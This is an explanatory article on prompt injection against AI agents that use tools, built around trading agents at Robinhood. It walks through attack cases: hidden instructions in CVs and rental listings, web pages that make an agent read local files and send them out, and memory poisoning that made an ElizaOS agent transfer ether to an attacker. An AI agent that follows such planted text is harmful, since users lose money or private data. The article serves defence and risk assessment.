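# When prompt injection becomes dangerous: AI agents that read untrusted content and can act on it

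## What prompt injection is and why tools make it matter

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It happens when a model reads text that someone else wrote and follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the people who run or use the software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it, which the model might follow.

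In a system that only produces text, the damage from prompt injection is usually a bad answer. It can be much worse when the model runs as an agent, as many now do. An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, and a *tool* is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a web page or places an order. The model only writes text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the program carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Some calls only fetch information, but others have a *side effect*, meaning a change outside the conversation, such as a payment or a deleted file.

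An agent's *operator* is whoever sets it up, and its *user* is the person it works for, though they are often the same person. *Untrusted content* is any text or image the model receives that someone other than the operator or user could have written or altered. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, classifies prompt injection by how it reaches the model. In *direct* injection, the user types the offending text, usually to override the operator's rules. In *indirect* injection, the text arrives in content the system reads, such as a web page, a document or tool output, and the user is typically the victim.

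### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words stored as numbers, and computes which token is likely to come next. The program appends that token and repeats the calculation. Anything the model should take into account in a particular task has to be in the sequence. For an agent, the sequence typically opens with the operator's standing instructions and a description of the tools, followed by the user's request and then the text that each tool call returns. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

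Developers label the parts of a model's input. OpenAI's documentation for one of its message formats ranks five roles from most to least authority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A web page fetched by a tool ranks at the bottom, below even the model's own earlier output. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and no separate mechanism makes the model treat low-ranking text as information rather than instructions. The model follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to. OpenAI reports that training on conflicting instructions made its models more robust to injections in tool output. When that training falls short, it says, "the model may follow the wrong instruction."

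In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned to each token. They found that the assignment depended more on how the text sounded than on the label around it. This fits earlier behavioural studies they cite, in which moving instructions from one role to another often did not change the output. The classifiers need access to a model's internals, so it is less certain how closely the finding applies to closed commercial models.

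This mixing can change a model's behavior even without an attacker, as in an incident Willison describes in a June 2024 post, later collected in his series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). A developer had built a demonstration chatbot that searched a software manual, pasted the closest passages next to the user's question, and sent both to a model. The search always returned something, however poor the match. When someone asked for the meaning of life, it returned a release note containing a sample command that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as a gerbil. The command was meant as an example for human readers, but the model followed it as an instruction once the program had pasted it into the input.

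### The name, and the comparison with SQL injection

The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The flaw became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, was told to translate a passage and instead followed the instructions in it. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after the much older problem of SQL injection.

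Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by joining its own fixed text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a user name. If the visitor types characters that end the name and start a new command, the database runs that command too. The translation program likewise joined the developer's instruction and the stranger's text into a single string.

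SQL injection can be prevented with a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever goes into the blank as a value, so nothing a visitor types there can become a command. Willison at first hoped language models could work the same way, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that a GPT-3 variant already accepted two separate inputs, and that text in the data input could still take it over. Separate inputs achieve little if the model cannot keep instructions and data apart. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added to the original post that a parameterised prompt looked extremely difficult,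 if not impossible, on the models' current architecture.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, has since warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous because it leads experienced web engineers to expect a fix of the kind they already know. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The usual countermeasures are to train the model to prefer real instructions, mark the data as data, or scan for suspicious text. David C argues that all of them try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, so prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010. Even with a known fix, it took a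 decade of breaches before safer defaults made the attacks rare.

This argument concerns architecture and can't be used to predict how often a given model will fail. Current models fail far less often than GPT-3 did. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a public challenge in which 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant, though he adds that this is no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Training can make failures rare without making them impossible, and an attacker who can keep trying can keep looking for an attempt that works.

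### From the user to the stranger

In the translation examples, the user was also the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term *indirect prompt injection*. Companies had begun connecting models to search engines, email and other services, and the paper showed that an outsider with no access to someone's assistant could still steer it by placing text where the assistant was likely to read it. The team demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which security engineers work hard to avoid. They also foresaw the move to agents and warned that models acting as gatekeepers to other systems would become riskier as human oversight decreased.

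People often confuse prompt injection with *jailbreaking*, which is an attempt to get past a model's safety training, as when a user coaxes it into explaining how to make napalm. Willison argued in a March 2024 post that an attack is prompt injection only if an application combines trusted text with untrusted text. A jailbreak mostly produces an embarrassing screenshot for the company that made the model, while an injection harms whoever relies on the application, and how badly depends on what the application can do. The two overlap because some products keep part of their safety rules in the operator's instructions, where injected text can override them.

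The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters to anyone buying protection, because a filter trained on jailbreaks detects attempts to obtain forbidden material. An email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures contains nothing forbidden, and it would be routine if the user's manager had sent it to a human secretary. It is an attack because of who wrote it, and a model does not reliably have that information.

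### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, at a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

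Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's analysis, the trouble was that the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had "no way to keep them apart". His preferred remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the user's output. A user with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

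An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can use its user's payment card is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The payment service checks that the card is valid but cannot detect that a web page prompted the payment. David C considers this a better comparison than SQL injection, with one reservation. Engineers could fix the compiler by making it declare which authority it was using for each file, but there is no dependable way to trace a language model's action back to the part of the input that prompted it. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises reducing the likelihood of an attack and the harm it can do, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

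OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens the problem to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. The analogy is looser but leads to similar practical advice. Companies train their staff to recognise phishing, and sensible ones also make sure that one deceived employee cannot empty the company's accounts.

### The same page, read by two systems

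In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an AI for help finding an apartment, and one listing contains text meant to make the AI choose it regardless of what the user wants. Suppose the user wants a holiday flat near a station for under €900 a week, and the AI fetches five listings. The fourth is overpriced and a long way out, and its owner has hidden a line in it telling AI systems to rank it first.

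The first system is a chatbot that can only answer. The five listings go into the sequence, the model follows the hidden line, and the chatbot recommends the fourth flat. The user opens the listing, sees the price and the map, and goes back to the other four, having lost a few minutes. Greshake and colleagues warned that people tend to over-trust a confident summary, so she might instead book without looking. Even then, she would be making the booking herself and could have checked the listing first.

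The second system uses the same model and reads the same five pages, but its operator has also given it a tool that pays deposits from the user's saved card. The user has asked it to find a flat and book it. The model makes the same mistake as before, but now its output is a tool call with a recipient and an amount. The program runs the call because it is correctly formed, and the card company accepts the card. The user first learns about the flat from the receipt, after the deposit has been paid.

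In the second case, the user no longer compares the recommendation with what she wanted before the agent books, although the model is no easier to fool and the listing is no more deceptive. A program executes any well-formed call it receives, using her money and her authority. The mistake can also spread, because the booking confirmation is added to the sequence the model reads, and the agent may go on to buy train tickets to the wrong part of town. An operator can restore the user's check by requiring her approval before any payment, as OpenAI does for purchases in its own agent, but the protection then depends on how carefully she reads what she approves.

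The Frontier Model Forum makes the same comparison between agents, noting that an injection that does little inside a tightly restricted agent could expose data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. David C suggests judging the risk by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker could use the chatbot to write a misleading paragraph, but could use the booking agent to spend from the card, up to any limit enforced outside the model. Two well-known rules of thumb, Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Rule of Two", are meant to identify which combinations of access are dangerous.

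The owner of the fourth flat could also have left out the hidden line and lied, giving the price as €700 and the station as two minutes away. This is a *false-information attack*, in which the planted text is an untrue statement that the agent acts on, rather than an instruction. Some researchers call it information injection. The chatbot would pass the lie on to a user who could check the map, while the booking agent would pay the deposit. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in a web page would do no better, because the page contains none and the user asked the model to read prices and locations from listings.

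## Deciding which combinations of access are dangerous

The booking agent was dangerous because it could both read a stranger's listing and charge its user's card. Other agents are harder to classify, especially when their owner has combined a dozen tools from several suppliers. Each published test lists two or three properties and classifies an agent as dangerous if it has all of them. The tests list different properties, so they can give different results for an agent that handles money.

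### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, and the external channel sends the private data to the attacker. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails even if the model follows the instruction.

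An agent can communicate externally without an email tool, because any web request, even one that only loads an image, can pass data to whoever runs the site. A link can do the same when the user clicks it. A single product can also supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools offered by other companies. An agent using that server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private code and expose it by creating pull requests (proposed code changes).

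Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products where researchers found this weakness. The vendors quickly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel the data left through. People who connect a mail tool from one company to a web tool from another have no vendor to fix it for them, so he advises them to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is too low for web security.

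The trifecta is a test for data theft, and it misses other kinds of harm. A trading agent with no private data and no way to message outsiders doesn't meet it, yet a planted post could still lead the agent to spend its owner's savings on a worthless token. Some later writers use the term more broadly. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, attributes to Microsoft a version in which the agent can "communicate with and act upon" external services. Microsoft was analysing OpenClaw, an agent with full privileges on its user's computer, so the broader wording covers actions such as installing software. But this version still requires access to private data, so the trading agent doesn't meet it either.

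### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers actions as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

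To "change state" means to cause a side effect. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation", rather than operate autonomously.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads incoming mail (A), searches the inbox (B) and sends replies (C). Because it has all three properties, a spam message could make it collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. They can remove B by running it somewhere with no sensitive data, such as a test environment. They can remove C by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft.

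The other examples give up different properties. A travel assistant searches the web and has access to its user's personal details, so Meta has the user confirm every booking or deposit and stops the assistant from visiting web addresses it has built itself. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely, but only in an isolated browser with none of the user's logins. An internal coding agent changes live company systems with little human intervention, so its developers filter what it reads by author.

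In several of these designs, the agent keeps the tool. The travel assistant can still pay a deposit, and it counts as lacking C only because the user confirms the payment. The letters apply to an agent together with its controls, so a classification is reliable only if those controls work. Trusting email from close friends, for instance, is a weak way to remove A, since a friend can forward a stranger's text or have their account hacked.

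The rule applies per session because text the model has read stays in its input and can affect every later call. A new session starts with a fresh context window, without that text. Meta also allows some changes to an agent's access within a session. For example, an agent might start on the open internet without access to anything sensitive, then make a one-way switch that removes its ability to communicate and gives it access to internal systems.

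A fresh session gives little protection if the agent carries its notes over from the last one. *ASTELD* describes how an attacker could get OpenClaw's memory files changed so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart. A trading agent that saves notes on the morning's news and reads them in the afternoon is still processing untrusted content, even if it has stopped opening web pages.

Meta says that the rule supplements ordinary precautions, such as giving a program no more access than it needs. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Some uses are hard to fit within the rule, such as background processes that a person cannot usefully supervise. A trading agent meant to react in seconds is probably one of these. Meta also says the rule is not meant to prevent "lower consequence outcomes", such as misinformation in the agent's response.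 Treating misinformation as less serious makes sense when a person reads the response and decides what to do, but it can do as much harm as an injected command when a program turns the response directly into an order.

### The dispute over the "safe" pair

Meta's original diagram showed the three properties as overlapping circles, with the centre, where all three meet, marked as danger and the overlaps between two circles marked as "safe". Two days after publication, Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covered harms that his trifecta left out. But he objected to marking the pair of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, since an agent with both can do harm without access to private systems or sensitive data. He saw no tidy fix, because an exception for one pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

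Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on Hacker News that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. He wrote that an agent without B can change state and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" to its user's security. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox, where its actions affect nothing outside, and an agent cut off from production systems, the ones in real use. In the same discussion, one of the post's authors accepted the criticism of the label "safe", and Meta changed it to "lower risk". The author also said the rule was a minimum bar for preventing the most severe results of prompt injection and did not provide sufficient security by itself.

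Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it does so by making B very broad. If B includes every system in which a change could seriously hurt the user, then an agent with only A and C is low-risk by definition. Few readers would get this from the diagram, which lists user data, company secrets, production settings and source code under B. Most of these are things an attacker would want to steal, so a developer could easily conclude that an agent with nothing worth stealing lacks B.

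### The two-condition test

In Ayzenberg's reading, a tool that can change an important system gives an agent both B and C. Applying the rule to such an agent then requires asking only whether it reads untrusted content and whether it has a tool that could do serious harm.

Invariant Labs, a research division of the security company Snyk, uses this shorter test in a scanner for MCP tools. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced the method as "toxic flow analysis", where a toxic flow is a dangerous combination of individually harmless tools. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two kinds. A data-leak flow requires a source of untrusted content, a tool that exposes private data, and a tool that can send information to the attacker, which are essentially Willison's three components. A destructive flow requires only untrusted content and a tool that can take an irreversible action, such as deleting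 files or sending money.

Security engineers have long distinguished *confidentiality* (keeping secrets) from *integrity* (preventing unauthorised changes). *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of security mistakes in MCP tools, applies the distinction to agents and puts "transferring value" under integrity. An attacker needs a channel for sending data out to steal a secret, but can make an agent carry out a bad trade without one.

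*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same idea as a design principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with negative side effects on the system or its environment. The agent may still act after reading the input, provided the input cannot cause a harmful action. The paper also recommends restricting the agent's output, since a link in an answer can leak data and a planted sentence can mislead the agent later.

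Meta took the name of its rule from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which also supports the shorter test. Chromium's policy lets programmers on the open-source project behind the Chrome browser combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, high privilege, and an unsafe implementation language, meaning one in which a small mistake can corrupt the computer's memory. A language model is arguably the agent's equivalent of the unsafe language, because its builders cannot rule out that a hostile input will take it over. Chromium's programmers can switch to a safer language, but an agent always contains a model, so under the rule it can have untrustworthy inputs or high privilege, but not both.

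The two-condition test is enough when the action itself does the harm, as with a payment, a trade or a deleted file. It can miss data theft, because a tool that looks harmless on its own can be dangerous in combination with another. Fetching a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that can also read its user's tax return could leak the return through the request. Any agent with access to private data therefore also needs to be checked against the trifecta.

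Judging tools one at a time can also miss combinations that leak data without any attacker. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one tool that fetches news and another that synchronises the user's preferences. The news tool stores its access token, a kind of password, in memory that both tools share. The preferences tool sends everything in that memory, including the token, to a different company's server. Neither tool's description mentions this, and the model sees only the descriptions.

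Tool descriptions can also be wrong. Santra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 13% of MCP tool descriptions did not match the tools' code. Their own system therefore analyses the code of the whole agent. In 43 real agents it found 123 paths that could lead to code execution or exposed credentials, and the team checked by hand that each path existed. They built working exploits for ten of the more serious flaws. A path in the code doesn't prove that an attacker could make the model follow it, although several of the exploits needed no decision by the model. Anyone applying either test should therefore use the code, as far as it is available, to work out what the tools can do together, rather than rely on their descriptions.

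### The links that must all hold

A count of properties can show that an agent is exposed, but it's less help in deciding where to intervene. For that it is useful to break the harm into conditions that must all be true:

1. A stranger can write to a source that the agent reads.
2. The stranger's text reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions.
3. The model follows the text as an instruction or believes it as a fact.
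4. The agent has a tool, or a combination of tools, that can carry out the harm.
5. Nothing outside the model stops the call.

The probability of harm from one attempt is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the links before it:

P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. Ordinary software can make some of them zero. For example, an agent with no access to a payment system cannot pay anyone. Training and filters have so far lowered the third factor but not brought it to zero. Meta can say that its rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically" because the rule limits what the model can reach even when it is deceived.

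A simpler version of the chain appears in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). An attacker needs a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) has a more detailed version, based on a type of failure that Snyk reported. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text in the page leads the agent to read local files and send their contents away. The paper traces this to four controls that fail together:

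- Text from the page can steer the model's later actions.
- The agent can combine a web tool and a file tool from separate MCP servers.
- The user's consent to a summary is not kept separate from consent to open files and send data.
- Each action looks valid on its own in the records, so the harm is visible only in the whole sequence.

The five links leave out poor records because an audit usually comes after the event. If a trading agent places a bad order, people may be able to use a good log to find out why, but still not recover the money.

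The published tests differ in where they block an attack. Someone using the trifecta can remove strangers' text, the private data, or the channel through which that data could be stolen. The Rule of Two offers much the same choice for a wider range of harms, and adds supervision as a check outside the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues focus on limiting how what an agent reads can affect what it does, so that strangers' text never determines a consequential action.

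None of these approaches relies on the model to recognise an attack. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. A filter in front of the agent would find such an attack as hard to catch as a lie, and it often lacks the context to judge it. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do.

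False information can affect an agent's actions by the same path as an injected command. If someone invents a merger in a forum post, a trading agent may treat it as real and place an order based on it. The agent's owner should therefore treat any source of information that a stranger can influence as untrusted, even one that could never contain a command.

### Whether a funded account is a "sensitive system"

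Suppose a trading agent reads public news and can place orders from an account holding €5,000. The model never sees the account's password, because the program attaches it to each order. The agent clearly has A and C. If it also has B, the Rule of Two requires supervision. Otherwise, it falls into the "lower risk" overlap and may run unsupervised.

The agent arguably lacks B, because it has no secrets to leak and placing an order looks like a change of state, which is C. In Meta's travel example, paying a deposit is part of C and B covers the user's personal information, which seems to support this reading.

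But the coding example supports the broader reading. Access to production systems gives the agent B, and the ability to change them gives it C. A funded account is similar, because the agent cannot place an order without access to the account. More directly, Ayzenberg clarified that an agent without B cannot touch any system that matters to its user's security, and most people would say that their savings matter. The narrower reading would also let an agent spend those savings unsupervised because of a stranger's post, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection.

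A funded account should therefore count as a sensitive system, so the owner of a live trading agent cannot satisfy the rule by giving up B, because the agent would have no real money to trade. The owner has to keep untrusted content away from the agent, restrict its orders, or supervise it.

Meta sets no minimum amount. An account with €20 in it may not matter to its owner, and it could be reasonable to treat it like a sandbox if the agent cannot borrow or draw on another account. David C's question for the NCSC is useful here: how much could the owner lose if an attacker could use the agent's tools directly?

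### Three agents compared

Three hypothetical agents read the same news sites and public forums, from a fixed list of addresses. The summariser writes a daily digest for its owner and can do nothing else. The paper-trading bot places simulated orders. The live trader places real orders from a funded account, without approval or limits. It can see its balance, but can send nothing except orders to its broker.

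| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Two-condition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Not met: no private data or outside channel | Satisfied: A only | Not met: no consequential tool |
| Paper-trading bot | Not met: no private data or outside channel | Satisfied: A and C | Not met: the orders move no real money |
| Live trader | Not met: no channel for sending data to an attacker | Broken: A, B and C, if the account counts as sensitive | Met: untrusted content and real orders |

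The trifecta gives the same result for all three agents, which is correct for data theft but doesn't help an owner worried about losing money. The Rule of Two separates the live trader from the others only if its owner reads B as Ayzenberg does. The two-condition test makes the same distinction without that reading, so it is the better first check for an agent that trades.

Small changes can move an agent to a different row. If the summariser's owner lets it read brokerage statements and fetch any web address, it has all three parts of the trifecta, although it still cannot trade. The paper-trading bot becomes a live trader as soon as someone connects it to a funded account, even if its model, instructions and sources stay the same. It also becomes one in effect if another program copies its simulated orders into a real account.

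## Mapping what a trading agent reads and what it can do

To apply any of these tests, an owner needs to know what the agent reads, who could have written it, and what the agent can do. Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million customers, is a useful example because it lets AI agents trade in real accounts and publishes much of this information. The same questions apply to other firms that let customers connect agents, including eToro, Public and Coinbase.

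### What Robinhood gives the agent

Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading in beta on 27 May. Customers connect an agent from another company, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to Robinhood's MCP server, the program that gives the agent access to the broker's tools. In late September, Robinhood (2026) announced a second version, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer named an agent, chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and could then tell it in plain English to, for example, buy $200 of Ford stock.

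Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, written when the beta covered only shares, lists ten tools:

- Seven fetch information: the customer's accounts, the value of the portfolio, share positions, current prices, the status of orders, whether a share can be traded, and the ticker symbol for a company.
- One simulates an order and returns any warnings.
- One places an order.
- One cancels an order that is still open.

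The tool that places orders is the obvious danger, but the tool that cancels them can also lose the owner money. If the owner has a standing order to sell a share when it falls below a certain price, an agent that cancels it removes the owner's protection against further losses without making a trade.

The agent can read more accounts than it can trade in. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions and past transactions. It can place trades only in a separate account, which the customer opens and funds for that purpose. A customer with $80,000 at Robinhood who moves $500 into the agent's account limits the trading risk to that $500, but the agent can still read the records for all $80,000.

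An agent that never trades may still expose these records to theft. If it runs on a general-purpose AI platform, it can often search the web as well as read the records, so it may meet Willison's lethal trifecta. A Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers appeared to use their agentic accounts mainly for research, so they may face this risk.

None of the ten tools fetches news, but one of Robinhood's suggested prompts asks the agent to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Another asks it to use news, "social sentiment" and recent prices to argue for and against a stock. An external agent has to get this material from its own platform or another service. Robinhood's tool list therefore shows the agent's access to prices and its owner's records, but not the inputs that strangers can write.

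The prompt about little-known companies is probably the riskier of the two. Fewer people write about these companies, so a single planted article could make up much of what the agent finds. Their shares also tend to trade in small volumes, which makes the price easier to move.

### Whether a person approves each trade

At launch, Robinhood said that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate". It also warned that agents could trade without confirmation if their owners had told them to act without asking. The in-app version is stricter, with customers approving each trade by default, though they can turn this setting off at any time. Roberts describes confirmation as something users can opt for, but Robinhood's announcement and product page both describe it as on by default.

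External agents do not yet have the same protection. Finder, a financial comparison site, cites Robinhood's documentation as saying that approvals are still rolling out for accounts connected through MCP and that some customers don't have them. So even after the September change, not every agent trading at Robinhood waits for its owner's approval.

Customers can ask an external agent to show them each order before placing it. But that request is just more text in the model's input, and a planted instruction might override it. The simulation tool has a similar weakness if the model decides whether to call it. An approval setting that Robinhood enforces on its own servers would hold the order regardless of what the model wrote. Until customers have found that setting in their own accounts and seen it stop an order, they should assume that an external agent can trade unattended.

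Robinhood also has a more chatbot-like assistant. It may fill in an order ticket, but no transaction goes through until the customer confirms it on the final screen, according to Robinhood's *cortex assistant disclosure*. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, Agentic Trading lets customers skip that step, and FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, lists agents acting without human approval among the new risks in its 2026 report.

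### Who can write what the agent reads

An owner can map what an agent reads by asking, for each source, who can put content there and what verifies their identity. The answers below are for a typical trading agent with web access and memory.

| Input | Who can write there | How the source is authenticated |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange prices | Anyone who trades, by affecting the price | The broker or exchange supplies the feed over a secure connection |
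| Company filings | The company, and others with a duty to report, such as large shareholders | The regulator's system checks the filer's login, but does not vouch for the contents |
| News wires | The wire's journalists, and companies that pay it to distribute press releases | The feed identifies the wire, which may or may not have checked the story |
| Social posts | Anyone with an account | The platform checks a password, but often not the person's identity |
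| Web pages | The site's owner, anyone who can comment or advertise there, and anyone who breaks in | A secure connection identifies the site, but not the author of each passage |
| Tool descriptions and outputs | The tool's supplier and, for outputs, whoever wrote the material the tool fetched | The connection identifies the supplier's server, but not where the text came from |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent's operator, and anyone whose text that agent has read | A login may identify the other agent, but not the sources behind its message |
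| Stored memory | The agent, anyone whose text it has read, and anyone with access to the storage | Often nothing, because a note may not record its origin |

Authentication shows where information came from but is only weak evidence that it is true. A company can lie in a filing it submits under its own login. A price is harder to fake, because moving it takes real trades, and a number can't contain a written instruction. But someone with enough money can still push up the price of a thinly traded share, and an agent that buys whatever is rising will buy on that false signal.

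Untrusted content can also look more trustworthy after it passes through a company's product. Robinhood's Agent Apps let an in-app agent subscribe to data from outside suppliers. Most sell data such as options data, company fundamentals or weather forecasts, but Narravance's ChatterFlow Viral Stocks Detector tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter" about thousands of US stocks. The agent receives this tool's output from a known company, even though it is based on posts written by strangers.

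The risk depends on what the supplier passes on. If the agent gets only a popularity score, a command hidden in a post cannot reach it, although a false rumour repeated by many accounts could still raise the score. If the agent gets quotations or summaries, a hidden command might also reach it. In either case, the owner should record the app as a source of social posts.

The risk of fake popularity is greater for small crypto tokens. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) warn that one person could use many fake accounts to make a token look popular, sell the token as a crypto trading agent buys it, and leave the agent's owner with the loss. They did not test this.

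If an owner has one agent do research and another place the trades, the trading agent already reads messages from another agent. The research agent's summary comes from the owner's own software, but it can still contain a stranger's claim, or even an instruction, picked up from a web page. Roberts also raises the possibility of trading agents conferring and moving in or out of an asset together.

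### Memory carries an attack into later sessions

Many agents save notes about their user's preferences and past tasks, then add the relevant ones to the model's input in later sessions. Users don't have to repeat themselves, but planted text can persist in the notes, as in the OpenClaw example.

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. In one demonstration, the attacker used the chat service Discord to plant a false record in the agent's memory. The agent used the same memory on every platform, so when a different user later asked it on X to transfer some ether, Ethereum's currency, it sent the money to the attacker. The only hostile text in that user's session came from the agent's memory.

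The team then built a benchmark of crypto tasks, such as transferring tokens and placing orders, and tested four models on 135 multi-step tasks. They put the same core attack text either in data the agent fetched or in its stored memory. The models resisted the fetched text much better. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, was near zero for fetched text with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model tested, but still 55.1% for false memories with the most advanced reasoning model. Telling the agents to distrust suspicious content, or to get confirmation before any financial transaction, helped far more against fetched text than against false memories. Patlan and colleagues think this is because an agent treats its memory as a trusted history of its own work.

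The researchers placed the false memories themselves, so the 55.1% figure measures what a model does once its memory is corrupt, not how often a stranger could corrupt it. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. When the team trained a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. But that test used simpler, single-step tasks, and an attacker who knew about the training might do better.

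Newer studies suggest that the weakness has outlasted those models. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) followed planted information through 155 long tasks that each spanned several sessions. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though the effects on the agents' later behaviour varied substantially. *MemSecBench* (2026) found a similar result across every tested combination of model and agent software. However, an owner cannot infer their own agent's failure rate from these findings.

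*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which content gets written to an agent's memory. It finds that agents that save and retrieve notes more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover attacks through memory. For example, a filter that checks web pages as they arrive may never check the notes an agent retrieves a month later.

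An agent can also distort information when saving it to memory. *MemSecBench* gives the example of a temporary payment procedure for a new supplier, which becomes a standing rule if the agent saves the payment details but leaves out the expiry date. A trading agent could similarly save a note to hold a share until Thursday's results, leave out the date, and keep holding the share for months.

For an external agent at Robinhood, any such memory is stored by the AI platform or on the customer's computer. Robinhood's disconnect button stops the agent from trading but doesn't delete the saved notes, so a false one could affect the agent again once the customer reconnects it. The customer therefore needs to know where the notes are and how to read and delete them. Saving the source and date with each note also helps, provided that ordinary code adds them and the model cannot change them.

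### What each action could cost

The other half of the map lists what the agent can do. For each action, the owner needs to know the largest loss it could cause, whether anyone can reverse it, and who would notice it. Robinhood's trading tools don't offer some of these actions, but other agents can take them, and a customer can add them by connecting another service.

| Action | Largest possible loss | Can anyone reverse it? | Who would notice? |
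|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Everything in the trading account, or more if the agent can borrow or take on obligations | The owner can cancel an open order, but can usually only trade out of a completed one at the current price | The owner, if they read the broker's notifications |
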